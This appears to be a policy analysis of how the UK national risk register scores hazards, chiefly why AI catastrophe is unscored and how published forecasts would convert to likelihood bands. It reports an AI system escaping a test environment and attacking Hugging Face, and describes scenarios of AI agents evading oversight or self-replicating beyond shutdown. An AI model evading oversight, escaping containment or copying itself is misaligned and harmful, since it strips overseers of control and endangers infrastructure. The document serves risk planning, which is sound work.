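People looked up this analysis because a pandemic had happened, which creates a selection problem. A fair test of the government's likelihood classes would also have to include its seven other analyses from 2012 to 2019. Even eight scenarios are a small sample. If each had a 1% chance of happening in any five years, by far the most likely result over that period would be that none happened.

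### The ash cloud and the missing entry

The Icelandic eruption of 2010 can't be checked against a rating, because volcanoes were not yet in the register. If Beddington was right that nobody had thought about the risk from Iceland, officials overlooked it rather than judging it to be below the threshold for inclusion.

Evidence that an Icelandic eruption could harm the UK existed before 2010. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015) describes the Laki eruption of 1783 and 1784, which released sulphur dioxide and other gases for months. The pollution was visible across the UK and coincided with mass crop failure and thousands of excess deaths. The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull was relatively small, but much of Britain's airspace closed for six days because north-westerly winds and high pressure happened to bring the ash over the country.

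By 2015 the register covered both ash-rich and gas-rich eruptions. In the 2025 edition, the Cabinet Office gave its main volcanic scenario a 5–25% chance of occurring within five years, which is the second-highest likelihood score. The risk had previously been absent from the matrix, though Iceland had not become more dangerous in the meantime.

Officials may have overreacted to a recent and expensive surprise. A chance of 5–25% in five years means an average interval of between 17 and 97 years. The chance of no second event on that scale in the 16 years after 2010 is 40% if the true interval is 17 years, and 85% if it is 97 years. So even for a risk that scores 4, 16 years without another event would not show which end of the band was right. Checking the ratings within decades requires looking at a group of risks.

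Testing calibration cannot reveal disasters that officials failed to list, like this one, because it covers only the published ratings. The best available check is to go through past emergencies and count how many were on the register when they happened. The ash cloud was not on the register. COVID-19 is arguable, because the register listed a coronavirus outbreak but not a coronavirus pandemic.

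### The Iberian blackout

Events in other countries can test a rating for a rare event sooner. In 2025 a cascading voltage surge caused major power cuts across Spain and Portugal. The Cabinet Office writes in its guide to the 2026 register that the new edition includes what officials learned from these power cuts, but that a national power outage "remains a low likelihood but catastrophic level risk". The lesson it draws is about the consequences, since a loss of power can quickly bring down water, communications and transport as well.

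Leaving the likelihood unchanged was defensible. Suppose 30 countries have grids about as reliable as the British one, and each has a 1% chance of a national blackout in five years. Together they should have one about every 17 years, so the failure in 2025 is no reason to think that 1% is too low. If each country's chance were 0.1%, the group should have one only about every 170 years, and a blackout in 2025 would be a good reason to doubt the figure. Pooling countries can therefore reveal a large error in the lowest band within a lifetime.

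Pooling records from several countries only works if the countries are comparable. Grids differ in design, and an outage that engineers repair within hours is not the same event as one that lasts for days. Spain and Portugal also lost power together, so counting their blackout as two independent failures would overestimate the risk.

The wording makes the British rating harder to test than it need be. An event can count for or against a percentage, but it is difficult to say what would count against "low". Elsewhere in the guide, officials call a total failure of the electricity network "highly unlikely", which on the intelligence yardstick would put the failure in the same likelihood band as the pandemic. They were presumably using the words in their everyday sense.

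### The health scores of 2026

UKHSA's Health Security Risk Assessment is the first detailed rating of disease risks since the Inquiry reported. The agency calls it the 2025 edition, although it came out on 11 June 2026. It covers 22 risks over five years, and UKHSA rates an influenza pandemic and a coronavirus pandemic highest. All the respiratory risks score between 3 and 5 for likelihood, and their impact ranges from limited to catastrophic.

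The influenza scenario comes from the pandemic entry in the 2025 national register. In this scenario, 33.5 million people have symptoms over two years, about 1.3 million of them need hospital care, and the economic cost is £1.9 trillion. UKHSA's overall impact scores can differ slightly from those in the national register, even for the same scenario, because UKHSA averages its measures of harm and uses some different measures.

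The coronavirus scenario fills the gap in the older assessments. It has 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year, 500 times the deaths in the 2019 entry. It closely resembles 2020, except that a vaccine takes only about three months to develop. Officials who once planned for a repeat of SARS now have a scenario for a repeat of COVID-19, but a worse coronavirus is possible.

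UKHSA still uses some scenarios in which an outbreak is contained. Its bird flu scenario has 2,000 human cases and 500 deaths, similar to the old SARS entry. But the agency now states that the scenario assumes the outbreak comes under control, and refers readers to the influenza pandemic scenario if it doesn't. This is an improvement because planners can see that the small number of deaths depends on a successful response. For emerging infections in general, UKHSA likewise attributes the minor or limited impact to early detection and to conditions in the UK that are unlikely to support sustained spread.

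UKHSA acknowledges it has not written a pandemic scenario for every route of transmission, which may make respiratory diseases look worse than the rest. It also decided that its method was unsuitable for "Disease X", a hypothetical unknown pathogen, and expects such a disease to resemble one of the listed scenarios. The Cabinet Office, by contrast, uses "disease X" to name the national register's pandemic risk and gives it a score of 4.

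Past events are little help in scoring the risk of a coronavirus pandemic. There has been one such pandemic since SARS appeared in November 2002. One event in 24 years is consistent with a chance of anywhere from 0.5% to 69% over the next five years, so any score from 2 to 5 would be possible.

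## Why the UK register lists AI but does not score it

An estimate of the risk of a coronavirus pandemic can draw on at least one past case, but advanced AI has never caused a catastrophe. The Cabinet Office has not had to choose a score for AI because it classes AI as a chronic risk, and the matrix does not include chronic risks.

### AI in the registers of 2023, 2025 and 2026

AI first appeared in the register in August 2023, as Tech Monitor reported. The Cabinet Office gave it a three-paragraph box next to climate change, antibiotic resistance and organised crime. In the box, officials described opportunities, uncertainty and government plans, including a global summit on AI safety and a central function to monitor AI risks. They did not describe a scenario or explain why they counted AI as a chronic risk. In the main text they wrote that AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute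 risks", but both of their examples, more misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness, would build up slowly.

In the 2025 edition, the Cabinet Office repeated that sentence and replaced the boxes with a list of 26 chronic risks, including "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)". The analysis behind the list was still classified, but the government published a version of it in July 2025 as the Chronic Risks Analysis, which has four pages on AI.

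In those pages the Cabinet Office focuses on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Officials expect large gains in productivity. They also list many harms, including biased decisions, fraud, convincing disinformation, lower income tax receipts if fewer people have jobs, and cyber attacks by people who previously lacked the skill. For the longer term, they are unsure how many jobs AI will displace, and they warn of an arms race that would make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse. They do not mention loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. Their closest remark is that advances in AI may outpace safety measures.

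In its guide to the July 2026 register, the Cabinet Office kept AI among the chronic risks but said it also makes acute risks worse. AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled attackers take part. Defence Online (2026) reported that the new edition responds to threats including AI-accelerated cyber attacks. In a progress report on its resilience plan, published the same day as the register, the Cabinet Office put AI under longer-term challenges and mentioned jobs, deepfakes and trust in public institutions. None of the register's eight new entries is about an AI system acting on its own.

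### Why chronic risks have no score

The government's reason is that chronic risks are systemic and long-lasting, so the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for them.

Criminals already use AI for fraud, so the chance of AI-enabled fraud in the next five years is 100%, which would score 5 on the likelihood scale. Climate change and organised crime would also score 5, so planners could not tell from the scores which of the three was growing fastest.

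Impact is just as hard to score, because a chronic risk has no end point at which officials could add up the damage. If AI cost the economy £2 billion a year, its economic cost would score 4 if counted over one year and 5 if counted over ten.

This is a good argument for leaving such pressures unscored, although the government once scored some of them. It does not show that every danger from AI is impossible to score. Officials give climate change no score, but they score floods and heatwaves by choosing a particular example of each.

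The main difference between chronic and acute risks is the response. Ministers deal with chronic risks by changing policy or operations, whereas an acute risk may need an emergency response. According to the 2025 register, chronic risks usually develop over a longer period, but not always, so speed does not separate the two categories.

Instead of scoring chronic risks, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science review the literature, test it with experts and run workshops on how each risk might develop. They then map which chronic and acute risks are most likely to affect each other. They also encourage organisations to combine several chronic risks into a short scenario and work through its consequences up to 20 years ahead. In one example, AI-designed ransomware becomes more common and more damaging while firms cannot recruit enough security staff. This is a sensible way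 to look for weak points, but it does not produce a score that planners could compare with the one for a flood.

### How AI is supposed to affect the matrix

AI can still influence the matrix through other risks. Whenever the government updates its assessment, departments must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in acute events and make them worse. The Chronic Risks Analysis links AI to two acute risks: cyber attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It includes the second because someone might use frontier AI to design a biological weapon.

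In the earlier example, an attack had a 4% chance of success, based partly on a 20% chance that the group had the skills. If AI tools raised that 20% to 50%, the overall chance would be 10% and the score would rise from 3 to 4. If they raised it only to 24%, the overall chance would be 4.8% and the score would stay at 3.

The register's scores may therefore not show the effect of AI. Officials plot cyber attacks on infrastructure as a group, which scored 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Yet Angela Eagle, the security minister, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July 2026 that nationally significant cyber incidents had more than doubled in the last year, to about 200 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

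The two are compatible because most of those incidents were probably much less severe than the scenarios in the register, and a likelihood can rise almost fivefold without leaving the 5–25% band. Better defences may also have offset some of AI's effect. But nobody outside government can tell from the matrix how much danger AI has added, or how carefully departments have looked for it.

The scores for medium-scale chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks did change, from 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact in 2025 to 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact in 2026. The most likely explanation is that officials now score a more severe scenario. If AI has made such attacks easier, the change of scenario would hide the effect on the scores.

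### The science department's AI risk register

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February that the government kept all risks in the register under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk, but he did not say whether the next edition would include those scenarios. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has its own AI risk register, which covers the full range of AI risks to the UK, including loss of control. The exchange appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions.

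Officials had therefore taken loss of control seriously enough to write scenarios about it, but left it out of the AI pages of the public analysis. Jarvis did not describe the scenarios or give their likelihood or impact. He also did not say whether DSIT uses the same five likelihood bands or whether local emergency planners can read its register.

It is unclear what DSIT means by "loss of control". In another question submitted on the same day, a parliamentarian asked how the department defines the term and whether other departments share the definition. According to Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, the minister who replied in March, gave no definition. He wrote that many experts take the possibility seriously, and described research at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

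The likelihood depends heavily on how a department defines the event. One might count any AI system that evades its operators for an hour, while another might count only a system that nobody can shut down. The first event could be hundreds of times as likely as the second.

By October the government was planning how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that perform complex tasks with little human supervision. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are working on this, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government warns that a major incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it is used to. It defines loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight.

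Ministers also plan to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, which could be very useful for estimating likelihood because near misses are usually far more common than disasters. The government will explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to better protect essential services such as hospitals against AI risks, including loss of control.

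Much of this is still undecided, and the Bill's scope could limit it. Baroness Northover told Eagle in July that attacks like those on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and the retailer Marks & Spencer would fall outside the Bill. If near-miss reporting had the same limits, officials would not hear about an AI agent that nearly shut down a car factory.

### Which AI scenarios are events

The October plans are hard to reconcile with treating AI only as a chronic risk. Acute risks are those that need an emergency response, and the government was preparing one for incidents involving AI agents.

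Whether an AI risk is a discrete event depends on the scenario:

| AI scenario | How it develops | Closest entry in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to attack hospital computers | Sudden | Cyber attack on the health and social care system |
| A group uses AI to design a biological weapon and releases it | Sudden | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks |
| Automation reduces employment and tax receipts | Slow | None |
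| Fake videos erode public trust for years, then set off riots | Slow, then sudden | Public disorder |
| Many services come to rely on one AI model, which then fails | Slow, then sudden | Digital resilience failure |
| An AI agent copies itself to computers around the world, and nobody can find every copy | Sudden, then lasting | None |

Only the loss of jobs and tax revenue is entirely chronic. The attacks on hospitals and the attack with a biological weapon are acute, and officials can score them under existing entries. The mixed cases are the hardest to handle. For the riots and the failed model, officials could treat the long build-up as chronic and the crisis as acute. The escaped agent would begin as an acute emergency but might never fully end. Responders could restore the first services within days and still have to search for copies years later.

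The register already lists some risks as both chronic and acute. Animal diseases are on the list of chronic risks, and four animal disease outbreaks have scores on the matrix. Terrorism, state threats and cyber security also appear in both places. Reliance on digital platforms was a chronic risk in 2025, and a year later the Cabinet Office added digital resilience failure as an acute risk. Officials can therefore class AI as chronic and still add an acute AI entry.

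Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that in July 2026 an AI system OpenAI was testing escaped from a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reportedly took a week to realise that the system was outside its test area. The incident was acute, in that it was a discrete event that needed an urgent response, but it was nowhere near severe enough for the national register.

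The incident also doesn't fit neatly into the register's division between malicious and non-malicious risks. It was an accident on OpenAI's part, but Hugging Face had to deal with an intruder. To score a larger version, officials would have to decide whether to assess it over two years, as they do for malicious risks, or over five, as they do for non-malicious ones.

### Who wants more recognition of AI risk

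Mohamed's question is the most direct request for an acute entry. In a Commons debate reported by Westminster Brief, the opening speaker said AI could directly harm or kill people by escaping human control, as well as through autonomous weapons, cyber attacks and biological threats.

Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads a broader campaign to have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, formally recognised as a threat to national and global security. More than 125 lawmakers support it, according to Ahmed. ControlAI, the group behind the campaign, also organised the appeal described in City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, in which the former defence secretary Des Browne and the former environment minister Zac Goldsmith called for tighter regulation.

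Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI in the UK. In a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, he argued that such a system could seize control of critical infrastructure and run influence operations. Adding superintelligent AI to the risk register would be a much smaller step than a ban, but it could reasonably be part of formally recognising the technology as a security threat.

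The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded in a joint briefing paper that the UK was inadequately resilient to AI risks. The summary on Longterm Wiki emphasises dealing with risks as close as possible to their source, while AI is being developed and deployed. That supports more preparation, but listing AI as an acute risk would provide only part of it, because the register is mainly used to plan for what happens after prevention has failed.

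The strongest practical argument for an entry is that a department would have to own the risk and make sure that plans exist, and independent experts would review its estimates. The scenario could also affect the National Resilience Planning Assumptions, which officials use to test the government's 23 response capabilities. DSIT's register may lead to some of the same work, but Jarvis's answer doesn't show that it does.

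### Weak evidence, overlap and fast change

The main argument against an acute entry is the lack of evidence. The House of Lords Library explains that experts have identified theoretical ways people could lose control of autonomous AI, but that the likelihood and impact are uncertain. According to Parallel Parliament, when a parliamentarian asked DSIT whether current risk models for frontier AI were adequate, Narayan replied that part of the AI Security Institute's job was to make the evaluation of AI risks more rigorous and reliable, but did not say that the models were adequate.

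Under the older method, officials could exclude a risk because they had too little evidence to assess it, so doing the same with loss of control would be consistent. But they do score the risk of a pandemic caused by a disease that nobody has identified. Officials can count past pandemics, whereas for AI they have incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which show that a system can escape but not how often an escape would become a national emergency. This is a reason to give an AI entry a very long uncertainty line, and perhaps to leave the score out.

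A better objection is that AI risks overlap with existing entries. If a cyber attack shuts down hospital computers, patients need the same help whether or not the attackers used AI. Parallel Parliament records a June 2026 question about AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, and Jarvis's answer likewise describes working with the owners and operators to manage cyber risk. Separate entries for AI-enabled versions of every attack would make the register longer without adding much to the plans.

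The overlap is much smaller for loss of control. At the July committee hearing, Northover asked how the government was dealing with cyber risks made worse by AI. Eagle and Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office mentioned the AI Security Institute but talked mostly about good cyber security, such as firewalls, access controls and software updates. These measures would help against an AI intruder too. But responders might also have to find copies of the system, shut down data centres and get help from its developer, none of which is part of an ordinary response to ransomware. Berger says the UK relies completely on American and Chinese models, so the developer would probably be abroad.

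Fast change is the weakest of the three objections, although an AI scenario could be out of date within months. In July 2026 the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, described in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). They range from slow progress and less disruption than expected to a take-off with "severe risks". Choosing one reasonable worst case from such a wide range would be difficult.

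But the process for updating chronic risks is even slower. The government can now update acute risks one at a time, while it describes the Chronic Risks Analysis as a snapshot and plans to publish the next one before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. Officials also score cyber attacks, even though that threat changes quickly. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its method for the national assessment and considering several scenarios for each risk, with changes from 2027. Using several scenarios would suit AI better than using one.

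Officials could also describe an AI emergency in the register without scoring it, as they have done with other risks. In the 2025 edition, the Cabinet Office kept its entry on malicious drones but removed the matrix that scored it. It also lists end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and receiver read a message, as a chronic risk, but has not published an assessment because the analysis is still under review. With an unscored entry on loss of control, officials could tell planners which consequences to prepare for without pretending to know the likelihood.

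### What the classified assessment may contain

The classified National Security Risk Assessment may have an AI entry. In the 2026 guide, the Cabinet Office says it does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas. In 2023 it gave national security and commercial reasons for leaving information out. Both reasons could apply to a loss-of-control scenario, since publishing it might expose weaknesses in critical infrastructure or disclose information that AI companies had shared in confidence.

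Jarvis referred Mohamed to DSIT's register instead of the national assessment, which is weak evidence that the assessment had no such entry in February 2026. However, a minister would be unlikely to reveal a secret entry in a public answer. If there is one, local resilience forums may be able to use it, because the government shares the assessment with them. Most of the businesses whose computers an escaped AI system might attack would not know about the entry.

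## What score an AI catastrophe would receive

People outside the UK government cannot tell whether officials have secretly scored AI, but researchers working for the US government have published an assessment of AI and five other global dangers. Forecasters have also published percentages that anyone can convert to the UK's likelihood bands. The converted scores range from 1 to 4, depending on the forecaster, the definition of catastrophe and when the forecaster expects the danger to arrive.

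### The American assessment

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which covers events that could set back civilisation worldwide or end the human species. The Secretary of Homeland Security must report expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The law requires figures for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible". The report must include threats with a very low likelihood, but British officials have used an inclusion threshold to leave such threats out.

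The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, the federal emergency agency, commissioned *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) from a research centre run by RAND, a policy research organisation. The report covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each risk, it examines how a catastrophe could develop, what harm it would do, how good the evidence is, whether the risk will change in the next decade, and what could reduce it.

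They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. Their scale for deaths has four levels, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more", so it separates disasters that the UK would group in its top impact band.

The researchers gave likelihoods for the six dangers where they thought the evidence allowed it, but did not plot them on a risk matrix. The last column below converts their figures to UK scores over five years. The figures are for events anywhere in the world, so a scenario limited to serious harm in the UK could score lower.

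| Danger | Likelihood according to Willis and colleagues | UK score |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 metres across | About once in 100 years | 3 |
| Asteroid about 300 metres across | About once in 100,000 years | 1, at the old inclusion threshold |
| Asteroid about 3 km across | About once in 10 million years | Below the old threshold |
| Super-eruption | About once in 15,000 years | 1 |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to above 80% | 1 to 4 |
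| Warming of more than 4°C | Below 1% | None, as the change is gradual |
| Pandemic | No figure; natural pandemics will increase | None |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | None |

Willis and colleagues use "deep uncertainty" to mean that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, which model describes the problem, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. They think AI could make existing dangers worse, for example by giving a military commander a false warning of a nuclear strike, helping somebody design a pathogen, or failing while controlling part of a power grid. But they found too little evidence that such effects would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

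They also considered a takeover in which AI leaves people permanently powerless. They found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years, and called its likelihood over a longer period, such as 100 years, unknowable.

The researchers' judgement does not imply a likelihood score of 1, because they warn against treating low confidence as low probability. It also dates from 2024. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the most capable systems made huge advances in autonomy, cyber capability and the ability to speed up AI research in the year to September 2026. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also provided a case of a system escaping from a test, which nobody had in 2024.

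### Why RAND gave AI no number

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not concentrating on probabilities. The evidence on several of the dangers, especially one as new as AI, is so thin that they would have little confidence in a probability from any source, including carefully structured expert interviews. They also think that comparing such different processes by probability alone would hide more than it revealed.

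These are good reasons not to publish a single figure for AI, but weaker reasons not to publish a range. The researchers gave a range for nuclear war, from almost zero to more than 80%, and had the estimates to do the same for AI. Their AI chapter cites surveys of machine learning researchers from 2016 and 2022, both with a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction, and a similar survey from 2019 with a median of 2%.

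A more serious gap for emergency planners is that the assessment lists no ways to make the effects of an AI catastrophe less severe. The researchers list only ways to make one less likely, such as developing safer systems and keeping the ability to undo a deployment. They consider response and recovery "not applicable" because AI could cause a catastrophe in too many undefined ways. The British government evidently disagrees, at least about smaller emergencies, since it began planning in 2026 for incidents involving AI agents.

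The next official American rating may not come until about 2033. According to PolicyRisk's *§823 Report required*, the law required the first report within a year of December 2022 and requires another every ten years. RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers the same six dangers but measures public opinion about them.

### Which forecasts can be converted

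A forecast needs a probability, a defined event and an end date before it can be converted to a UK band. If the risk is the same every year, the formula used earlier for accidents and attacks then gives the probability over five years. Many of the best-known AI forecasts have no end date.

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026). The question set no time limit. If the researchers meant 5% within ten years, the chance over five years is 2.5%, which scores 3. If they meant 50 years, the five-year chance is 0.5%, which scores 2, and if they meant 150 years, it is 0.17%, which scores 1.

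The audience at the Harvard event answered a slightly different version of the question, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. They had chosen to attend an event about the danger, so the gap is not surprising, but it shows how much a government's score could depend on whom officials invite to the workshop.

Several estimates by prominent people also lack details needed to place them on the UK matrix. As quoted by Axios, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which leaves both the date and the event unspecified.

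### An eightfold disagreement inside one band

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, set dates for its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the organisers recruited experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave it 3%.

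If the risk is constant over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' figure comes to about 0.02% in any five years and the experts' to 0.195%. Both are below 0.2%, so both score 1, even though the two forecasts differ by a factor of eight.

The two groups' estimates imply very different numbers of deaths. For a country of 69 million people, a 0.02% chance of extinction amounts to roughly 17,000 expected deaths over five years, and a 0.195% chance amounts to about 135,000. A finer scale would have separated the two estimates, which fall in classes A and B on the Dutch scale and L2 and L4 on the Swiss one.

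The experts' score of 1 is also sensitive to the date of their estimate. If they gave the same 3% chance of extinction by 2100 at the end of 2026, with 74 years left instead of 78, the five-year chance would be 0.206% and the score would rise to 2.

The two groups' forecasts fall into different bands for a less extreme catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The tournament medians for this happening by 2100 were 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts. These convert to about 0.14% and 0.8% over five years, which score 1 and 2.

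Forecasters' estimates of AI risk can differ by much more than the two medians do. For a later study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute picked 22 people because they disagreed about the danger, and had them work through their differences. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. These estimates convert to about 1.4% and 0.008% over five years, which score 3 and 1.

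The forecasting records of superforecasters and experts so far do not help officials decide which group to trust. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

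The experts were also less wrong about three other AI tests. But across all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well were no more or less worried about long-term risks than people who did badly, so the AI results don't clearly favour the experts. The tournament's extinction figures are also four years old and come from people who expected slower progress than has occurred.

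### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate answers for two possible futures: one in which progress is slow and AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and one in which progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

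The table shows the median expert's forecast, the chance over five years and the UK score. Each forecast is assumed to run from mid-2026 to the end of the year named.

| Progress by 2030 | Forecast to 2030 | Forecast to 2050 | Forecast to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08%; 0.09% in five years; scores 1 | 1%; 0.205% in five years; scores 2 | 2%; 0.14% in five years; scores 1 |
| Rapid | 1%; 1.1% in five years; scores 3 | 5%; 1.04% in five years; scores 3 | 10%; 0.7% in five years; scores 2 |

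The same experts' forecasts of the same event would produce different scores depending on which forecast officials chose. The forecast to 2030 best matches a register that assesses risks over five years. A forecast to 2100 mostly reflects the experts' views on the second half of the century.

The speed of progress matters more. Going from slow to rapid progress multiplies the forecast to 2030 by more than twelve and raises its score from 1 to 3. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that rapid progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill 10% of the world's population, since some expected a smaller accident to frighten governments into acting first.

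Officials do not know whether AI progress will be slow or rapid, so they could weight the two futures by their probabilities. If these were the only possibilities, any probability of rapid progress between about 11% and 89% would give a combined chance of between 0.2% and 1% over five years, which is a score of 2. Officials would have to be nearly certain about the pace of AI to reach any other score. However, a 2 would be too high for the slow future and too low for the rapid one.

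### Hubinger's estimate and the assumption of constant risk

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, gives a much higher figure. Axios reports his personal view that the odds of human extinction within the next decade are over 10%. Hubinger publicly supported Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced on 9 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the 81st issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes the surge of public attention that followed the resignation.

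If the chance of surviving ten years is 90% and the risk is constant, the chance of surviving five is the square root of 0.9, or 94.9%. That leaves a 5.1% chance of extinction in five years, just inside the band for a score of 4. Since Hubinger said "over" 10%, 5.1% is a minimum. Any ten-year figure from 10% to about 44% would score 4. On the matrix, human extinction would then be in the same square as the pandemic, with 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

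But Hubinger does not seem to think the risk is constant. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he considers the risk from existing models "low" and worries about future systems that could improve themselves. If most of the danger comes late in the decade, the chance in the first five years is below 5.1%.

A small change in how the risk is spread over the decade could change the score. If the chance for the decade is exactly 10%, the annual risk would have to grow by only slightly more than 1% a year to bring the chance in the first five years below 5% and the score down to 3. If the annual risk doubled every year, the chance would be about 0.3% in the first five years, which scores 2, and about 9.7% in the next five, which scores 4.

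In that case a register issued in 2026 would rate AI well below a pandemic, and one issued in 2031 would rate the two equally, even though the forecast for the whole decade had not changed. Ministers who waited for the higher score would have lost the five years in which prevention was easiest. The case for the 15-year assessment that the House of Lords committee wanted is therefore stronger for AI than for any of the natural hazards, because the chance of a volcanic eruption, for example, does not double every year.

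Officials should also be careful when converting Hubinger's figure, because it is one person's judgement, not derived from a model or a record of past events. Axios observes that within an AI laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The figure still has some value, since he knows the systems well and the UK already uses expert judgement to score attacks, but officials have reason to treat it as one end of a range.

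### Two years instead of five

Officials could classify an escaped AI system as a malicious risk and assess it over two years, or as a non-malicious risk and assess it over five. The choice changes half of the scores below.

| Forecast | Chance in five years | Score | Chance in two years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction | 0.02% | 1 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Tournament experts, extinction | 0.195% | 1 | 0.08% | 1 |
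| Sceptical group, existential catastrophe | 0.008% | 1 | 0.003% | 1 |
| Concerned group, existential catastrophe | 1.4% | 3 | 0.6% | 2 |
| 2026 experts, 10% of people die, rapid progress | 1.1% | 3 | 0.4% | 2 |
| Hubinger, extinction | above 5.1% | 4 | above 2.1% | 3 |

Every forecast that scores more than 1 over five years scores one point lower over two years. A short period has another disadvantage for a threat that may be growing quickly, because it leaves out the years when forecasters such as Hubinger expect most of the danger.

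### A smaller disaster scores higher

Extinction is a poor scenario for a register that officials use to plan a response, because nobody would be left to respond. British officials set aside highly unlikely extremes before they score scenarios, so an official AI scenario would probably be one a government could survive.

The 2026 survey has a forecast closer to that. Experts gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the general public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Converted to five-year probabilities, these forecasts are about 18%, 22% and 8%, which all score 4. The band is wide enough that people whose 2050 forecasts differ by a factor of two would still give the event the same score.

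The constant-risk assumption works reasonably well here. The experts thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance of it happening by 2031. That puts the overall chance by 2031 at about 16% (a quarter of 62%), compared with about 20% if the risk were constant.

A likelihood score of 4 for this event would not transfer directly to the UK register, because the event could happen anywhere and officials score harm to the UK. If one in ten such events did that much harm in Britain, the five-year chance would be about 2% and the likelihood score would be 3. The threshold also covers disasters of very different severity. On the UK impact scale, fifty deaths would score 3 and $100 billion of damage would score 5.

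Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyber attacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, so existing register entries may already cover part of this risk. An entry for loss of control would need a narrower scenario, such as an AI agent that spreads through hospital and power company networks and that its developer cannot switch off. None of these forecasts gives a probability for such a scenario. Officials would have to ask experts for one and define the event precisely enough that they all estimate the same thing.

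### One score, a range or none

Planners know how to use a single score, but to produce one, officials would have to combine widely differing opinions, and the score would depend on how they did it. The ordinary average of the concerned and sceptical groups' five-year figures is about 0.7%, which scores 2. The geometric mean, which averages the two on a logarithmic scale like that of the matrix, is about 0.1%, which scores 1. Both methods are reasonable, but a planner who saw only the resulting score would not learn that one group thought the risk more than 160 times as high as the other did.

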